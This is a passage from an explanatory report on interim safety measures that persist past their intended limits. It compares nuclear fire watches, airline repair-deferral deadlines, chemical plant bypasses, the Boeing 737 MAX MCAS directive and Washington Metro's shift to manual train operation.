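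The second plant's solution may be safe, but it depends heavily on the analysis. Experts told GAO in 2008 that too few serious fires had occurred to provide good data, and that human error in manual actions was particularly hard to model. They also thought a risk analysis was harder for a regulator to review and enforce than a fixed rule.

The available cases include every kind of ending, though they are too few to show which was most common.

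| Problem and temporary safeguard | What happened | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Failed wrap, with a fire watch | The plant installed or upgraded wrap, or changed the area to reduce the fire risk | Replaced |
| Failed wrap, with a fire watch | The NRC agreed that other safety features made up for the wrap | Dropped, with no fix owed |
| Exposed cables, with a manual action | The NRC granted an exemption | Adopted |
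| Exposed cables, with a manual action | The plant changed its hardware so that it no longer needed the action | Replaced |
| Short circuits, with various measures | Some plants expected to miss the 2012 deadline | Overdue if the measures continued |
| Various defects at plants moving to NFPA 805 | The plant made changes, or its analysis showed that the defect added little risk | Replaced, or dropped with no fix owed |

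In 2020 the NRC wrote that most long-term fire measures, past and present, had come either from circuit problems for which it had temporarily relaxed enforcement or from plants moving to NFPA 805. The deadlines for the circuit problems had passed. Plants moving to NFPA 805 had individual deadlines in their licence documents, and the NRC said it would consider enforcement against any that missed them. It acknowledged that some measures had been in place for a long time, but did not say how many.

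The measures still in place in the early 2020s therefore included manual actions that the NRC had formally accepted, measures at any plants still completing the move to NFPA 805, and fire watches for newly discovered defects. Without a later count, it's impossible to say how many old measures were still in place past their deadlines.

On its public question page, last reviewed in October 2021, the NRC responds to the complaint that "interim" measures seem to have become permanent. It says that the interim fire safety measures arose from questions about how plants had interpreted the rules, not from failed equipment, and that plants have been making lasting changes. This reasonably explains many manual actions and the short-circuit dispute, but not the fire watches posted because of faulty seals and failed wraps.

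### The dispute over a time limit

The NRC made its strongest defence of long-term measures in an April 2009 letter about GAO's recommendations. It wrote that adequate compensatory measures provide comparable protection "regardless of how long those compensatory measures are employed". It argued that plants have several layers of fire protection and that the defects in question don't invalidate this approach. Its inspectors also check a sample of the measures. The NRC considered the recommendation closed without setting a maximum duration, although it planned to track long-term measures.

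In a 2017 petition, Lochbaum and Gunter argued that plants had routinely relied on compensatory measures during long-standing breaches of the fire rules. They wanted the NRC to specify by regulation which measures were acceptable, when they could be used, and the maximum time each could last. They also objected that the public had been able to comment on the fire rules but not on the measures used in their place, sometimes for years.

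One of the petitioners' examples was the redefined continuous watch at Waterford, which they described as a roving check every 15 to 20 minutes. Waterford's watch could leave the fire area altogether, although the interval sounds like the one the NRC allows within a single area. A continuous watch is normally for places without automatic detectors, so a fire could have burned for up to 20 minutes with neither a person nor a detector there to notice it. The petitioners complained that the NRC had given a "generic non-answer" and had taken no enforcement action.

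When the NRC refused the petition in 2020, it said the petitioners hadn't presented enough new information to justify changing the rules. On public participation, it noted that it had responded to 97 comments on its main fire protection guide in 2009. It also repeated that the long duration of some measures "does not introduce a safety concern". The NRC didn't mention Waterford in its reasons for refusal.

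The petitioners attached a list of incident reports to show how often plants needed fire watches. Two commenters on the petition instead took the list as evidence that plants were posting watches whenever they found a defect, as they should. The NRC agreed. But the reports can't settle how long watches stayed in place, because a plant can post one promptly and then leave it there for years.

The safety record gives the NRC some support. Plants reported 125 fires at 54 sites from 1995 to 2007, and the NRC classed all of them as having limited safety significance. Thirteen were serious enough for an "alert", the second-lowest of four emergency classes, but none threatened a reactor's ability to shut down safely. Many were in areas that didn't matter for shutdown, or happened while the reactor was already off. Plants reported another 27 fires between January 2008 and November 2011. According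 to the NRC and the industry, no fire since Browns Ferry had threatened a safe shutdown.

This is good evidence that serious fires are rare, but it reveals little about how well fire watches work, because the figures don't separate areas with a watch from areas with working fire barriers. They also generally exclude fires that lasted less than 10 or 15 minutes and didn't affect important equipment, which would include many that a watch caught early. The record covers roughly 1,350 reactor-years (about 104 reactors over 13 years). With no serious fires in that time, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate extends up to about 0.2% per reactor per year, so a small difference between watches and barriers could easily go undetected.

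How long a fire watch lasts matters unless "comparable" means exactly as good as the barrier the watch replaces. An equally good watch would add no risk and could continue indefinitely, but if a measure is less reliable than the barrier, the extra risk accumulates for as long as the measure lasts. NRC officials told GAO that they preferred barriers to human action because barriers were more reliable. GAO also reported the NRC's view that fire safety can be considered degraded when manual actions or compensatory measures replace passive protection.

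The table below illustrates this with two separate examples, both using invented rates. In the first, staff miss 1% of hourly patrols. In the second, relying on a temporary safeguard adds a 0.5% chance of a failure each year. This second rate is set high to make the effect visible and is not an estimate for a nuclear plant.

| Time in place | Hourly patrols due | Patrols missed at 1% | Chance of at least one added failure at 0.5% a year |
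|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8,760 | 88 | 0.5% |
| 18 months | 13,140 | 131 | 0.75% |
| 5 years | 43,800 | 438 | 2.5% |
| 10 years | 87,600 | 876 | 4.9% |

A missed patrol usually does no harm, because it matters only if a fire starts around that time and nothing else catches it. The chance that any given fire coincides with a missed patrol stays at 1% however long the watch lasts, but a fire is more likely to start during a ten-year watch than during an 18-month one. Even if the yearly risk stays constant, the total risk grows almost in proportion to the length of the watch. This calculation assumes that staff are as careful in year ten as in year one. If their attention slips, the risk is higher in later years.

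The NRC could accept all of this and still maintain that a plant is safe enough at every moment, and in that sense its 2009 statement may be correct. If the extra risk in a particular area is one in ten million per year, the risk over ten years is only one in a million, and an expensive repair may not be worthwhile. This supports assessing how much risk each measure adds, as GAO asked the NRC in 2008 to do for long-term measures, but it doesn't show that duration is irrelevant.

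The NRC also treats duration as important, since it expects plants to make repairs within 18 months. NFPA 805 requires plants to have procedures that limit how long a fire protection feature stays impaired and ensure that compensatory actions don't become a substitute for prompt repair. A rule like the one the petitioners wanted could have made the 18-month expectation binding while still allowing justified extensions. Plants would have had to defend each further delay, but not every plant would have had to shut down when the time ran out.

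## Fixed repair deadlines in aviation and in chemical plants

Airlines already work under the kind of time limit that Lochbaum and Gunter wanted for nuclear plants. An airline's minimum equipment list (MEL) names the items an aircraft may fly without, the conditions for doing so and the fixed number of days allowed for repair. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's guide *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (2023), the list isn't meant to let airlines fly with broken equipment indefinitely.

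### What may be broken at departure

By default, US rules require everything that affects an aircraft's airworthiness to work. The FAA introduced the MEL because some flights can be safe without some equipment. An aircraft that won't fly at night may not need a landing light, and one that stays out of icing conditions doesn't need its de-icing system. The list leaves out obvious essentials such as wings, engines and landing gear. Any airworthiness item that isn't on the list has to work, so if an item the airline forgot to include breaks, the aircraft can't fly.

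A board of FAA specialists develops a master list for each aircraft type from the manufacturer's proposal. Each airline then writes its own version, which the FAA has to approve. The airline's list can be stricter than the master list but not looser. Anyone proposing a new item has to explain how its loss would affect the crew's workload, what would happen in an emergency, and which further failure would matter most.

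Many entries also require a procedure. The letter M marks a task that someone, usually a mechanic, must complete before the aircraft flies, such as locking a faulty valve shut. An O marks a change in how the crew or dispatchers plan or operate the flight. For example, a crew without a working GPS unit might have to follow established airways. These procedures are temporary safeguards, although some entries only restrict where or when the aircraft may fly.

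The FAA won't approve a vague condition such as "alternate procedures are established and used". The airline has to write the actual procedure before it can rely on the entry. In the nuclear valve example, staff designed the manual action after the motor had failed, when they already had a reason to keep the reactor running.

Deferred defects, like workarounds at nuclear plants, can add up. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledges in *ED Decision 2014/004/R* (2014) that a master list is unlikely to cover every combination of broken items. Airlines therefore have to consider how the defects interact and how much work they add for the crew.

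### How long each repair can wait

The FAA and EASA sort listed items into the same four repair categories. The days allowed for repair exclude the day the defect is recorded. The UK extension terms below come from *ORO.MLR.105 Minimum equipment list*, a rule published by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA).

| Category | Time allowed for repair | Last day if recorded on 26 January | Extension a US airline can approve itself | Extension under the UK rule |
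|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Set separately for each item | Depends on the item | None | None |
| B | 3 days | 29 January | Up to 3 days, once | Up to 3 days, once |
| C | 10 days | 5 February | Up to 10 days, once | Up to 10 days, once |
| D | 120 days | 26 May (25 May in a leap year) | None | Up to 120 days, once |

A UK airline needs the CAA's approval for its extension procedure, and each extension must fall within the scope of the master list. The airline can extend a deadline only when events beyond its control have prevented the repair, and it must notify the CAA and plan to make the repair as soon as it can. The CAA doesn't allow extensions as a normal way of managing repairs. In the US, the FAA can take away an airline's right to approve its own extensions if the airline clearly abuses it.

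The longest standard repair deadline in aviation applies to the equipment that pilots can most easily do without. EASA reserves this deadline, category D, for items whose absence doesn't add to the crew's workload, and which the crew doesn't routinely rely on or depend on in their training and habits. These items are usually optional extras. In nuclear plants, by contrast, having a person do a machine's job well can help justify a longer repair deadline.

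As with a fire watch, the added risk grows the longer the repair is delayed. In an invented example, an aircraft flies ten hours a day, and the equipment that backs up the broken item has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in each flight hour. The chance that the backup also fails before the repair is due is about 0.3% over 3 days, 1% over 10 days and 11% over 120 days. A full extension roughly doubles the first two figures. When a manufacturer uses a numerical analysis to justify an entry, EASA expects the analysis to include the repair interval and any extension, so the original safety case should already cover the extra days.

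### From a broken instrument to a grounded aircraft

Distance measuring equipment is a radio instrument that tells pilots how far they are from a ground station. One condition the FAA would accept in an airline's list is that an aircraft may fly without it below flight level 240, about 24,000 feet (7,300 metres). Suppose a US airline's list includes this condition and puts the instrument in category C.

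At 10 a.m. on 26 January, a pilot records that the instrument has failed. The aircraft can't take off until the airline has repaired the instrument or formally deferred the repair. A mechanic confirms the fault, switches the instrument off and puts a notice beside it. The dispatcher now plans each flight below 24,000 feet and recalculates the fuel, since a jet usually burns more at lower altitudes.

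The ten days start on 27 January and end at midnight on 5 February. The replacement part doesn't arrive in time, so the airline approves a ten-day extension and notifies the FAA within 24 hours. The new deadline is midnight on 15 February. If the instrument still doesn't work by then, the aircraft stays on the ground unless the FAA grants more time.

When a fixed repair deadline passes, the airline must stop flying the aircraft unless it has completed the repair or obtained an extension. An aircraft that doesn't meet the conditions of its minimum equipment list isn't airworthy, and flying it breaks federal rules. An inspector can use the logbook and a calendar to establish that the deadline has passed, whereas the nuclear "first available opportunity" rule depended on judgement about what opportunities a plant had. Without a fixed deadline, a regulator has to show that a repair has taken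 too long, and the equipment can keep running in the meantime.

The deadline also gives managers a reason to act before it arrives. The FAA expects an airline to plan for parts, staff and hangar space. A supervisor should review every deferred repair, including the reason for any delay and the expected repair date. Once managers know when the aircraft will stop flying, they can compare the cost of an urgent delivery with that of cancelled flights.

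These short limits probably suit aviation better than nuclear power. Airlines fly many aircraft of the same type, so they can stock common parts and sometimes swap in another aircraft. A reactor may need a custom-made part, and shutting it down takes a large power source off the grid.

### Ways around the deadline

The most direct way to postpone a repair is to renew the permission. After a US airline has used its own extension for a category B or C item, it has to ask the FAA for another, and it can also ask for more time on category A and D items. In principle an extension can't exceed the original repair interval, but the FAA may authorise additional extensions in rare cases. A deadline with this kind of exception can still work, because somebody outside the airline has to agree to the delay.

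Regulators can also grant exemptions outside the normal extension system. Transport Malta (2025) lists one for a single aircraft's cargo fire suppression system that was valid for about six months, from 2 July to 31 December 2025. It's unclear from the entry whether the system was broken, and an exemption doesn't necessarily renew an earlier deferral. The list also includes an exemption for a broken taxi and landing light.

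Airworthiness directives, the mandatory orders that regulators also used for the Boeing 737 MAX, have their own deadlines, which an airline can't use its MEL to override. According to EASA's *AD specific queries*, EASA doesn't extend these deadlines in individual cases, but the national authority where the aircraft is registered can grant a temporary exemption in urgent, unforeseen circumstances or for a limited operational need.

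The FAA also limits an airline's ability to reclassify a broken item to gain repair time. An airline can't use a more lenient category than the master list assigns, so it can't move a category C item to D, which would extend the deadline from 10 days to 120. Items labeled "nonessential" don't need an A to D repair category, but the FAA allows that label only for equipment with no effect on safe flight, and an airline can't apply it to one component of an item already on the list. Changing the master list requires the FAA's approval.

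A repair that doesn't fix the fault is harder to catch. Suppose mechanics reset the faulty distance instrument on 5 February, it passes a test, and they close the deferral. It fails again on 6 February, which starts a new ten-day period ending on 16 February. They reset it that day, but it fails again on 17 February, which starts a third period ending on 27 February. By then the instrument has been unreliable for more than a month, but the airline hasn't missed a deadline or used an extension.

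This pattern doesn't prove bad faith, because intermittent faults are hard to diagnose and a mechanic may honestly believe the reset worked. But an auditor who counts each deferral separately would record two successful repairs and one still in progress. To see the problem, the auditor would have to link the records by aircraft and instrument and check whether the same fault came back.

The repair deadline also depends on when someone records the defect, because the FAA defines the day of discovery as the day the malfunction is entered in the aircraft's records. A pilot who notices a fault on Monday but doesn't write it down until Wednesday delays the deadline by two days. If nobody records the fault, the repair has no deadline, and the crew may also be flying without the procedure that should compensate for it.

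### Evidence on whether the deadlines hold

A 2025 audit of how the FAA oversaw maintenance at SkyWest Airlines gives some reason for doubt. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the responsible FAA office had failed for more than four years to resolve problems with the airline's "remote return to service" maintenance practices. FAA inspectors also didn't always recognise repeated violations of the same kind.

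AVweb's *DOT Watchdog Faults FAA Oversight Of SkyWest Maintenance Practices* reports that the audit also cited improper deferral of MEL items. It says the FAA had been working since 2021 to resolve 32 issues at SkyWest, the largest US regional airline, and that 26 had been addressed by the time of the audit. The 32 issues are not a count of late repairs. Even an improper deferral may not involve one, because an airline can also break the rules by deferring the wrong item or skipping a required procedure. The audit covers one airline with known problems, so it can't provide an industry-wide rate.

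The system has a gap, because an airline may have three days to repair an instrument, while the FAA can take years to correct how the airline manages repairs. The weakness in spotting repeat violations is also worrying, because someone has to look for repetition to detect repairs made in name only.

In a more recent case, the FAA (2026) proposed a $263,750 fine against Southern Airways Express in July 2026, alleging that the company had operated 29 commercial flights in April 2025 in a Cessna Caravan with a malfunctioning autopilot. The company had 30 days to respond. The FAA accused it of flying with required equipment out of order, not of missing a repair deadline, so the case is only indirect evidence about deferrals.

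Airlines should already have most of the data needed to calculate a true rate. The FAA expects each airline to track when it defers and completes each repair, and to report the extensions it approves itself. A regulator could also use these records to see how many defects returned soon after the supposed repair, though unrecorded defects would still be missing.

### Time limits that chemical plants set for themselves

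Chemical plants also put time limits on temporary arrangements, but they have more control over those limits. The US process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, covers plants that handle large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals. Before a plant makes a temporary change, its procedures must address how long the change will be needed, but the rule doesn't set a maximum number of days.

IEC 61511 is the main international functional safety standard for the automatic systems in process plants that stop a process when it becomes dangerous. It requires a plant to define the maximum time it may keep operating with a protection bypassed, and to provide compensating measures during the bypass.

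A storage tank might have a sensor that closes the inlet valve when the tank is nearly full. If the sensor fails, the plant might bypass it and assign an operator to watch a separate gauge and close the valve by hand. Suppose a manager authorises this for seven days, but a new sensor takes six weeks to arrive. If the plant's procedures allow unlimited renewals, the manager can sign five more seven-day permits. The bypass would then last 35 days beyond its first end date without ever being overdue on paper.

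An airline in a similar position could approve only one extension itself. The time limit on its aircraft was also set before the part broke, so nobody chose it to match a late delivery. The chemical plant's manager sets the limit after the failure, knowing how long the sensor will take and how much production a shutdown would lose. The manager can therefore easily choose a limit that fits the repair schedule rather than the risk.

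Chemical plants differ more from each other than aircraft of the same type do, so a universal ten-day limit could be far too strict for one tank and too lenient for another. But a plant could set a limit for each protection before that protection fails, and require someone outside the production team to approve any extension.

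## Boeing 737 MAX: pilot procedures while a redesign was pending

Minimum equipment lists cover broken parts on individual aircraft, but a design fault affects every aircraft of a type. The FAA deals with design faults through airworthiness directives, which can order a repair, ground the fleet or change how crews fly until a repair exists. In November 2018, nine days after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, the FAA changed the crews' instructions and let the fleet keep flying while Boeing redesigned the software involved. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

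### How one faulty sensor could push the nose down

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. At a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), they make the nose more likely to pitch up, which brings the aircraft closer to a stall. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS works only when the pilots are flying by hand with the flaps up. Boeing first designed it for tight turns and extended it to level flight during the test programme.

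The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on any given flight. Boeing described what would happen if that sensor wrongly gave a high reading in slides for an internal safety review on 15 November 2018, which the House Transportation Committee (2020) later printed in a hearing record:

1. MCAS moves the stabiliser nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, up to a limit of 2.5 degrees. This takes about nine seconds.
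2. The pilot pulls back on the control column. On a 737 this can stop the stabiliser from moving the wrong way, but MCAS bypasses that protection.
3. The pilot presses the trim switches on the control wheel, which stops MCAS and moves the stabiliser back.
4. Five seconds after the pilot lets go of the switches, MCAS starts again if the sensor reading is still high.
5. The cycle repeats until the pilot turns off two cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric trim.

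The pilot's correction therefore resets MCAS, which can then move the stabiliser nose-down again. If a pilot reverses only half of each movement, the stabiliser will have moved 5 degrees nose-down after four cycles. Boeing warned in its slides that repeated cycles could exceed "column authority", meaning that pulling back on the column would no longer raise the nose. Using the cutout switches alone doesn't correct this, because they leave the stabiliser where it is.

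Lion Air flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018, about twelve minutes after taking off from Jakarta, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). All 189 people on board died. MCAS activated more than 20 times during the flight, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The pilots' flight manual didn't describe MCAS, because the FAA had agreed to Boeing's request in 2016 to leave it out. The FAA had also agreed that pilots moving from the previous 737 model didn't need simulator training.

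A cockpit alert should have warned crews when the two sensors disagreed. Because of a software error, it worked only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which made up less than 20% of the fleet. The committee found that Boeing had known about the error since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020. Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the fault and didn't tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash. It had no temporary safeguard for the three-year delay, and nobody outside the company could ask for one without knowing that the alert was missing.

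### What the directive asked of pilots

Boeing sent airlines a bulletin on 6 November 2018. The FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2018-23-51* (2018), issued the next day, warned that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands and "possible impact with terrain". AVweb's *Emergency AD Issued On B737 Max* reported that airlines had three days to revise their manuals but could keep flying the aircraft.

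The directive relied on an existing emergency procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving without a command from the pilots. Crews were to follow the procedure if they noticed such movement together with any of nine signs, including a shaking control column, conflicting speed readings, and an autopilot that wouldn't engage.

Neither document mentioned MCAS by name. The FAA had removed the name from its draft, and its administrator, Steve Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar term might have confused crews in an emergency and argued that recognising the runaway mattered more than troubleshooting MCAS. That is reasonable if an MCAS failure looks like any other runaway. Mica Endsley, a human factors expert and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that it looked significantly different, and that the long list of signs didn't help pilots identify it.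 She also criticised the FAA for not requiring training. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on 10 November, after many had asked for information, and most MAX crews learned then that it existed.

Pilots also had very little time. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had expected a crew to respond successfully within four seconds, without allowing for several alarms going off at once. In a simulator in late 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's 2016 redesign then gave MCAS more control over the aircraft. The certified version moves the stabiliser about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in under ten.

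For a manual action at a nuclear plant, the NRC would ask whether staff can recognise the signal, have enough time and have trained for the job. There were good reasons to doubt all three for 737 MAX pilots. A fire watch puts an extra person beside a faulty seal, whereas the directive relied on the same two pilots Boeing had already counted on to catch a failure. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, defended this by saying the cockpit design was based on "pilot intervention and action". But if pilots were already the backup, reminding them of a procedure they were supposed to know probably added only a little protection.

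### The estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, FAA staff estimated how many accidents the defect would cause if Boeing never fixed it. They used the agency's standard method, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM), and assumed that one pilot in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation. They projected more than 15 fatal crashes, or about one every two years, and over 2,900 deaths during the fleet's lifetime, which the committee gives as 30 years for an eventual 4,800 aircraft.

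A simplified version of the calculation estimates crashes by multiplying the number of times a sensor fault triggers MCAS by the share of crews who fail to respond. If one crew in 100 fails, an estimate of 15.4 crashes implies about 1,540 such faults over the life of the fleet. If one crew in ten fails, the same faults would cause 154 crashes. The estimate therefore depends as much on the assumption about pilots as on the assumption about sensors.

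Accounts of the estimate differ. The committee says the estimate assumed that the November directive was in force. A Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Internal FAA Review Saw High Risk of 737 MAX Crashes* describes the risk "without agency intervention". The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* gives a fleet life of 40 years and presents the directive as a response to the estimate, although the FAA had issued the directive almost four weeks before. Some of the confusion may have arisen because there was more than one analysis. The FAA told FlightGlobal that it had used other TARAM results to support the directive.

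An FAA review board considered the December estimate on 11 December. The meeting form describes the risk to the fleet as "sufficiently low to allow continued operations" until airlines had installed the changes. Dickson later said that the FAA had used the analysis to help decide how quickly to require a fix, which it expected by July 2019. Fifteen crashes over 30 years is consistent with a low risk over eight months, because far fewer aircraft would be flying in the shorter period, and for much less time.

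By a rough calculation, the risk would have looked low. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15.4 crashes would mean about one for every 9,400 aircraft-years, or years of service by a single aircraft. The MAX fleet averaged about 310 aircraft over the 123 days between the directive and the Ethiopian crash, for a total of about 105 aircraft-years. The table applies the same crash rate to that period and varies only the share of crews who fail.

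| Share of crews who fail to respond properly | Crashes over the fleet's life without a fix | Chance of at least one crash in the 123 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (the FAA's assumption) | 15 | 1% |
| 10% | 154 | 11% |
| 50% | 770 | 43% |

At the FAA's assumed rate of crew failure, flying until the end of July 2019 would have carried about a 3% chance of a crash, if the fleet kept growing at the same pace. Some regulators might accept that risk for a few months, but the FAA had little evidence for the assumed rate. A single crash can't establish the true rate, and the estimate could also have been wrong about how often sensors fail. Still, a crash in those 123 days was about ten times more likely if 10% of crews failed than if 1% did.

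An FAA representative said such analyses often overstate the danger, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Clear from the beginning’*. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer who had done several, told The Columbian that the method takes a qualitative judgement and "makes it look quantitative". Both views can be true, since a number that looks precise can be wrong in either direction. The Department of Transportation's inspector general later found that the FAA had no quantified data on how pilots react to abnormal situations, according to HSToday. The agency therefore lacked evidence for the figure that mattered most to its decision.

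The inspector general also found that the FAA's steps after the crashes broadly followed its own risk assessment process. If so, that process allowed the FAA to rely on an untested assumption about people during the interim period. The inspector general made seven recommendations, all of which the FAA accepted. One was to document how it makes key decisions, such as whether to ground a fleet.

Dickson told the committee in December 2019 that the FAA hadn't known the root cause of the Lion Air crash when it made the estimate. The Indonesian investigators' preliminary report, published in late November 2018, indeed contained no analysis, as the House Transportation Committee (2019) noted. But in a later written answer, Dickson acknowledged that the FAA had known after the crash that a faulty sensor had led MCAS to push the nose down. He added that the agency had decided by the time it issued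 the directive that the permanent fix would be a design change.

### The second crash and the grounding

At a meeting on 27 November 2018, a Boeing official told the union that represents American Airlines pilots that the software changes would be ready in "maybe six weeks-ish", or around 8 January. The changes weren't ready by then, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft with the old software. It delivered nearly 150 between the two crashes, bringing the fleet to 387. In February 2019, the FAA described the Lion Air accident to the committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, as a "one-off".

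Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 left Addis Ababa for Nairobi on 10 March 2019 and crashed about six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. As in the Lion Air crash, a failed angle-of-attack sensor quickly set off several warnings and false readings. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired captain who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, described this to Congress and testified from his own experience that the shock of a sudden emergency is "huge" and interferes with a pilot's ability to analyse the problem and act.

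The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March, after other aviation authorities had already done so. According to The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes*, the agency said it acted as soon as it had verified satellite data. News reports conflict on what the inspector general found about the three days before the grounding. Flying's *FAA Overruled Engineers on Boeing 737 Max Grounding, DOT Watchdog Says* reports that FAA engineers saw similarities between the crashes and urged an immediate grounding, but senior officials overruled them. AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max* instead reports that officials waited for better data and did not override internal recommendations. Under either account, the FAA required stronger evidence to ground the fleet than it had required in December to keep it flying.

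The dispute over how much blame the pilots deserved lasted longer. Boeing's chief executive partly blamed crews for not "completely" following procedures, which suggests that they had followed some of them. The House committee concluded that Boeing and the FAA had overemphasised the Lion Air pilots' role and played down the design flaws, though it accepted that most accidents have several causes and that pilots' actions can be among them. Republicans on the committee called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

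The FAA had counted on 99 pilots in 100 responding properly, including tired and inexperienced ones. A procedure that works only for an unusually good crew isn't an adequate substitute for the missing protection. Whether a better crew could have saved either aircraft is much more relevant to assigning blame than to judging the safeguard.

The safeguard had been in place for 123 days when the second aircraft crashed, about as long as an airline may leave a category D item, usually optional equipment, unrepaired. An 18-month limit like those used in nuclear fire protection would not yet have expired, and the FAA had forecast a fix by July 2019, which was still months away. A deadline limits how long people are exposed to a risk, but someone still has to check how large the risk is on each flight before the first flight under the new procedure.

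### What it took to return

In November 2020, the FAA (2020) replaced the 2018 directive with one that required:

- new flight control software
- new display software
- changes to the wiring that controls the stabiliser
- a test of the angle-of-attack sensors
- new and revised crew procedures
- a test flight of each aircraft before it returned to service.

In a preliminary summary of its review, the FAA (2021) listed seven safety issues, more than in the 2018 directive: reliance on a single sensor, repeated MCAS commands, how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, how crews recognise and respond to a failure, the missing disagreement alert, other possible causes of a runaway stabiliser, and maintenance procedures.

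Pilots still had a procedure, but they no longer had to compensate alone for the original defect. The software changes therefore replaced the temporary safeguard two years after it began and 20 months after the grounding had made it irrelevant. The original six-week forecast was far too optimistic, although the later work covered much more than the software change Boeing had in mind in November 2018. It's impossible to know whether the narrower fix would have arrived by July 2019 if the second aircraft hadn't crashed.

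The FAA checked the design changes itself instead of delegating that work to Boeing. It also ran simulator tests of how long pilots took to react to an MCAS failure, the kind of evidence it had lacked in 2018. But Senate Commerce Committee staff concluded that Boeing had "inappropriately influenced" these tests. If so, the tests weren't fully independent of Boeing, whose design depended on pilots' reactions.

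### A limit on the engine anti-ice system

The MAX has since been subject to another temporary safeguard, this time for its engines. Crews use engine anti-ice to heat the engine inlet and stop ice from forming. In June 2023, Boeing told the FAA that tests and analysis had shown that using the system in dry air for more than five minutes could make the inlet hotter than its design allowed. This could happen at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2023), published on 10 August, limited how crews use the system.

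Too much heat could make the inner wall of the engine inlet fail and damage the surrounding housing. Pieces that broke off might smash a window or hit other important parts of the aircraft, causing the pilots to lose control (Claims Journal, *FAA Warns of Safety Hazard from Overheating Engine Housing on Boeing Max*, 2023). The problem affected 1,187 aircraft worldwide, 402 of them registered in the US (ch-aviation, *FAA flags issue with certain B737 MAX engine inlets*).

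The directive took effect on 25 August 2023, a month before the public comment period ended, AirInsight reported. Under it, crews could not use the system in dry air for more than five minutes. Boeing began redesigning the part, and the limits were to apply until the fix was complete, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Redesigning 737 MAX Nacelle Part Following Anti-Ice Testing Discovery*.

This is much easier than responding to MCAS. The crew has minutes instead of seconds, the aircraft is flying normally, and the action is to turn off a system they use routinely. The FAA also acted after tests, before any crash. But the pilots have to notice when they have left the moist air and remember to switch the system off, possibly on many ordinary flights.

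Occasional lapses add up, as they do during a long fire watch. If each of the 1,187 aircraft used engine anti-ice once a day and crews forgot the limit once in every 1,000 uses, there would be about 430 lapses a year, though most would do no harm because the inlet overheats only under certain conditions. The MCAS safeguard required pilots to perform a difficult task on rare occasions, and even four months was too long to rely on it. Each use of engine anti-ice carries little risk, so the total risk depends more on how long the redesign takes.

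New deliveries can also lengthen the wait for a permanent fix. The inspector general raised this concern about a different part of the MAX engine, the load reduction device, which can let smoke into the cockpit. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the inspector general's recommendation that the FAA closely monitor how long it takes to install a permanent solution on every MAX, because the work grows as Boeing builds more aircraft. The inspector general also found that airlines' training simulators didn't adequately reproduce the device or the smoke, so pilots had little chance to practise the response they would need before the fix.

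## Washington Metro: trains driven by hand from 2009

In June 2009 a Washington Metro train ran into a stationary train near Fort Totten station, killing nine people. The equipment that detects trains had not detected the stationary one. Metro then had operators drive every train by hand, which its general manager thought might last from a month to two years. The first lasting return to automatic driving came in December 2024, 15 and a half years later.

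### How Metro keeps trains apart

Metro's control system has two parts, according to *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on the crash. Automatic train protection detects trains and limits the speed of each one so that it can't hit the train ahead. Automatic train operation drives the train by accelerating, holding a speed within that limit and stopping at the platform.

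To detect trains, Metro divides its track into blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long (12 to 477 metres). An electrical signal runs through the rails of each block, and the system detects a train when the train's wheels short-circuit the signal. The protection system sends speed limits only to blocks where it detects a train. If a train receives no limit, its console shows 0 mph and it has to stop.

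After the crash, Metro switched all its trains to manual mode. In this mode, the operator controls acceleration and braking, but the protection system still slows the train if it exceeds the speed limit. Operators therefore still relied on the same equipment as before to detect the train ahead.

### The collision at Fort Totten

On the afternoon of 22 June, train 214 was following another train towards Fort Totten. Its operator was driving by hand, against Metro's rules, because he didn't trust the automatic system to stop in the right place at stations. He had slowed for the congestion ahead and entered one block at about 25 mph, below the limit of 45.

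The block's detection equipment produced a stray signal that looked like the one from an empty block. The system stopped detecting train 214 and no longer sent it a speed limit, so the train halted inside the block. The same circuit had failed to detect almost every train for five days, but faster trains could coast into the next block, where the system would detect them again. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so train 214, at 25 mph, needed only about 31% of the distance it would have needed at 45 mph.

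Train 112, running automatically, had stopped behind train 214. After 39 seconds, train 112's speed limit went back up to 55 mph and it set off. A curve and a fence hid train 214 from the operator. She applied the emergency brake before the collision, but the stopped train came into full view too late for her to avoid hitting it. She and eight passengers died.

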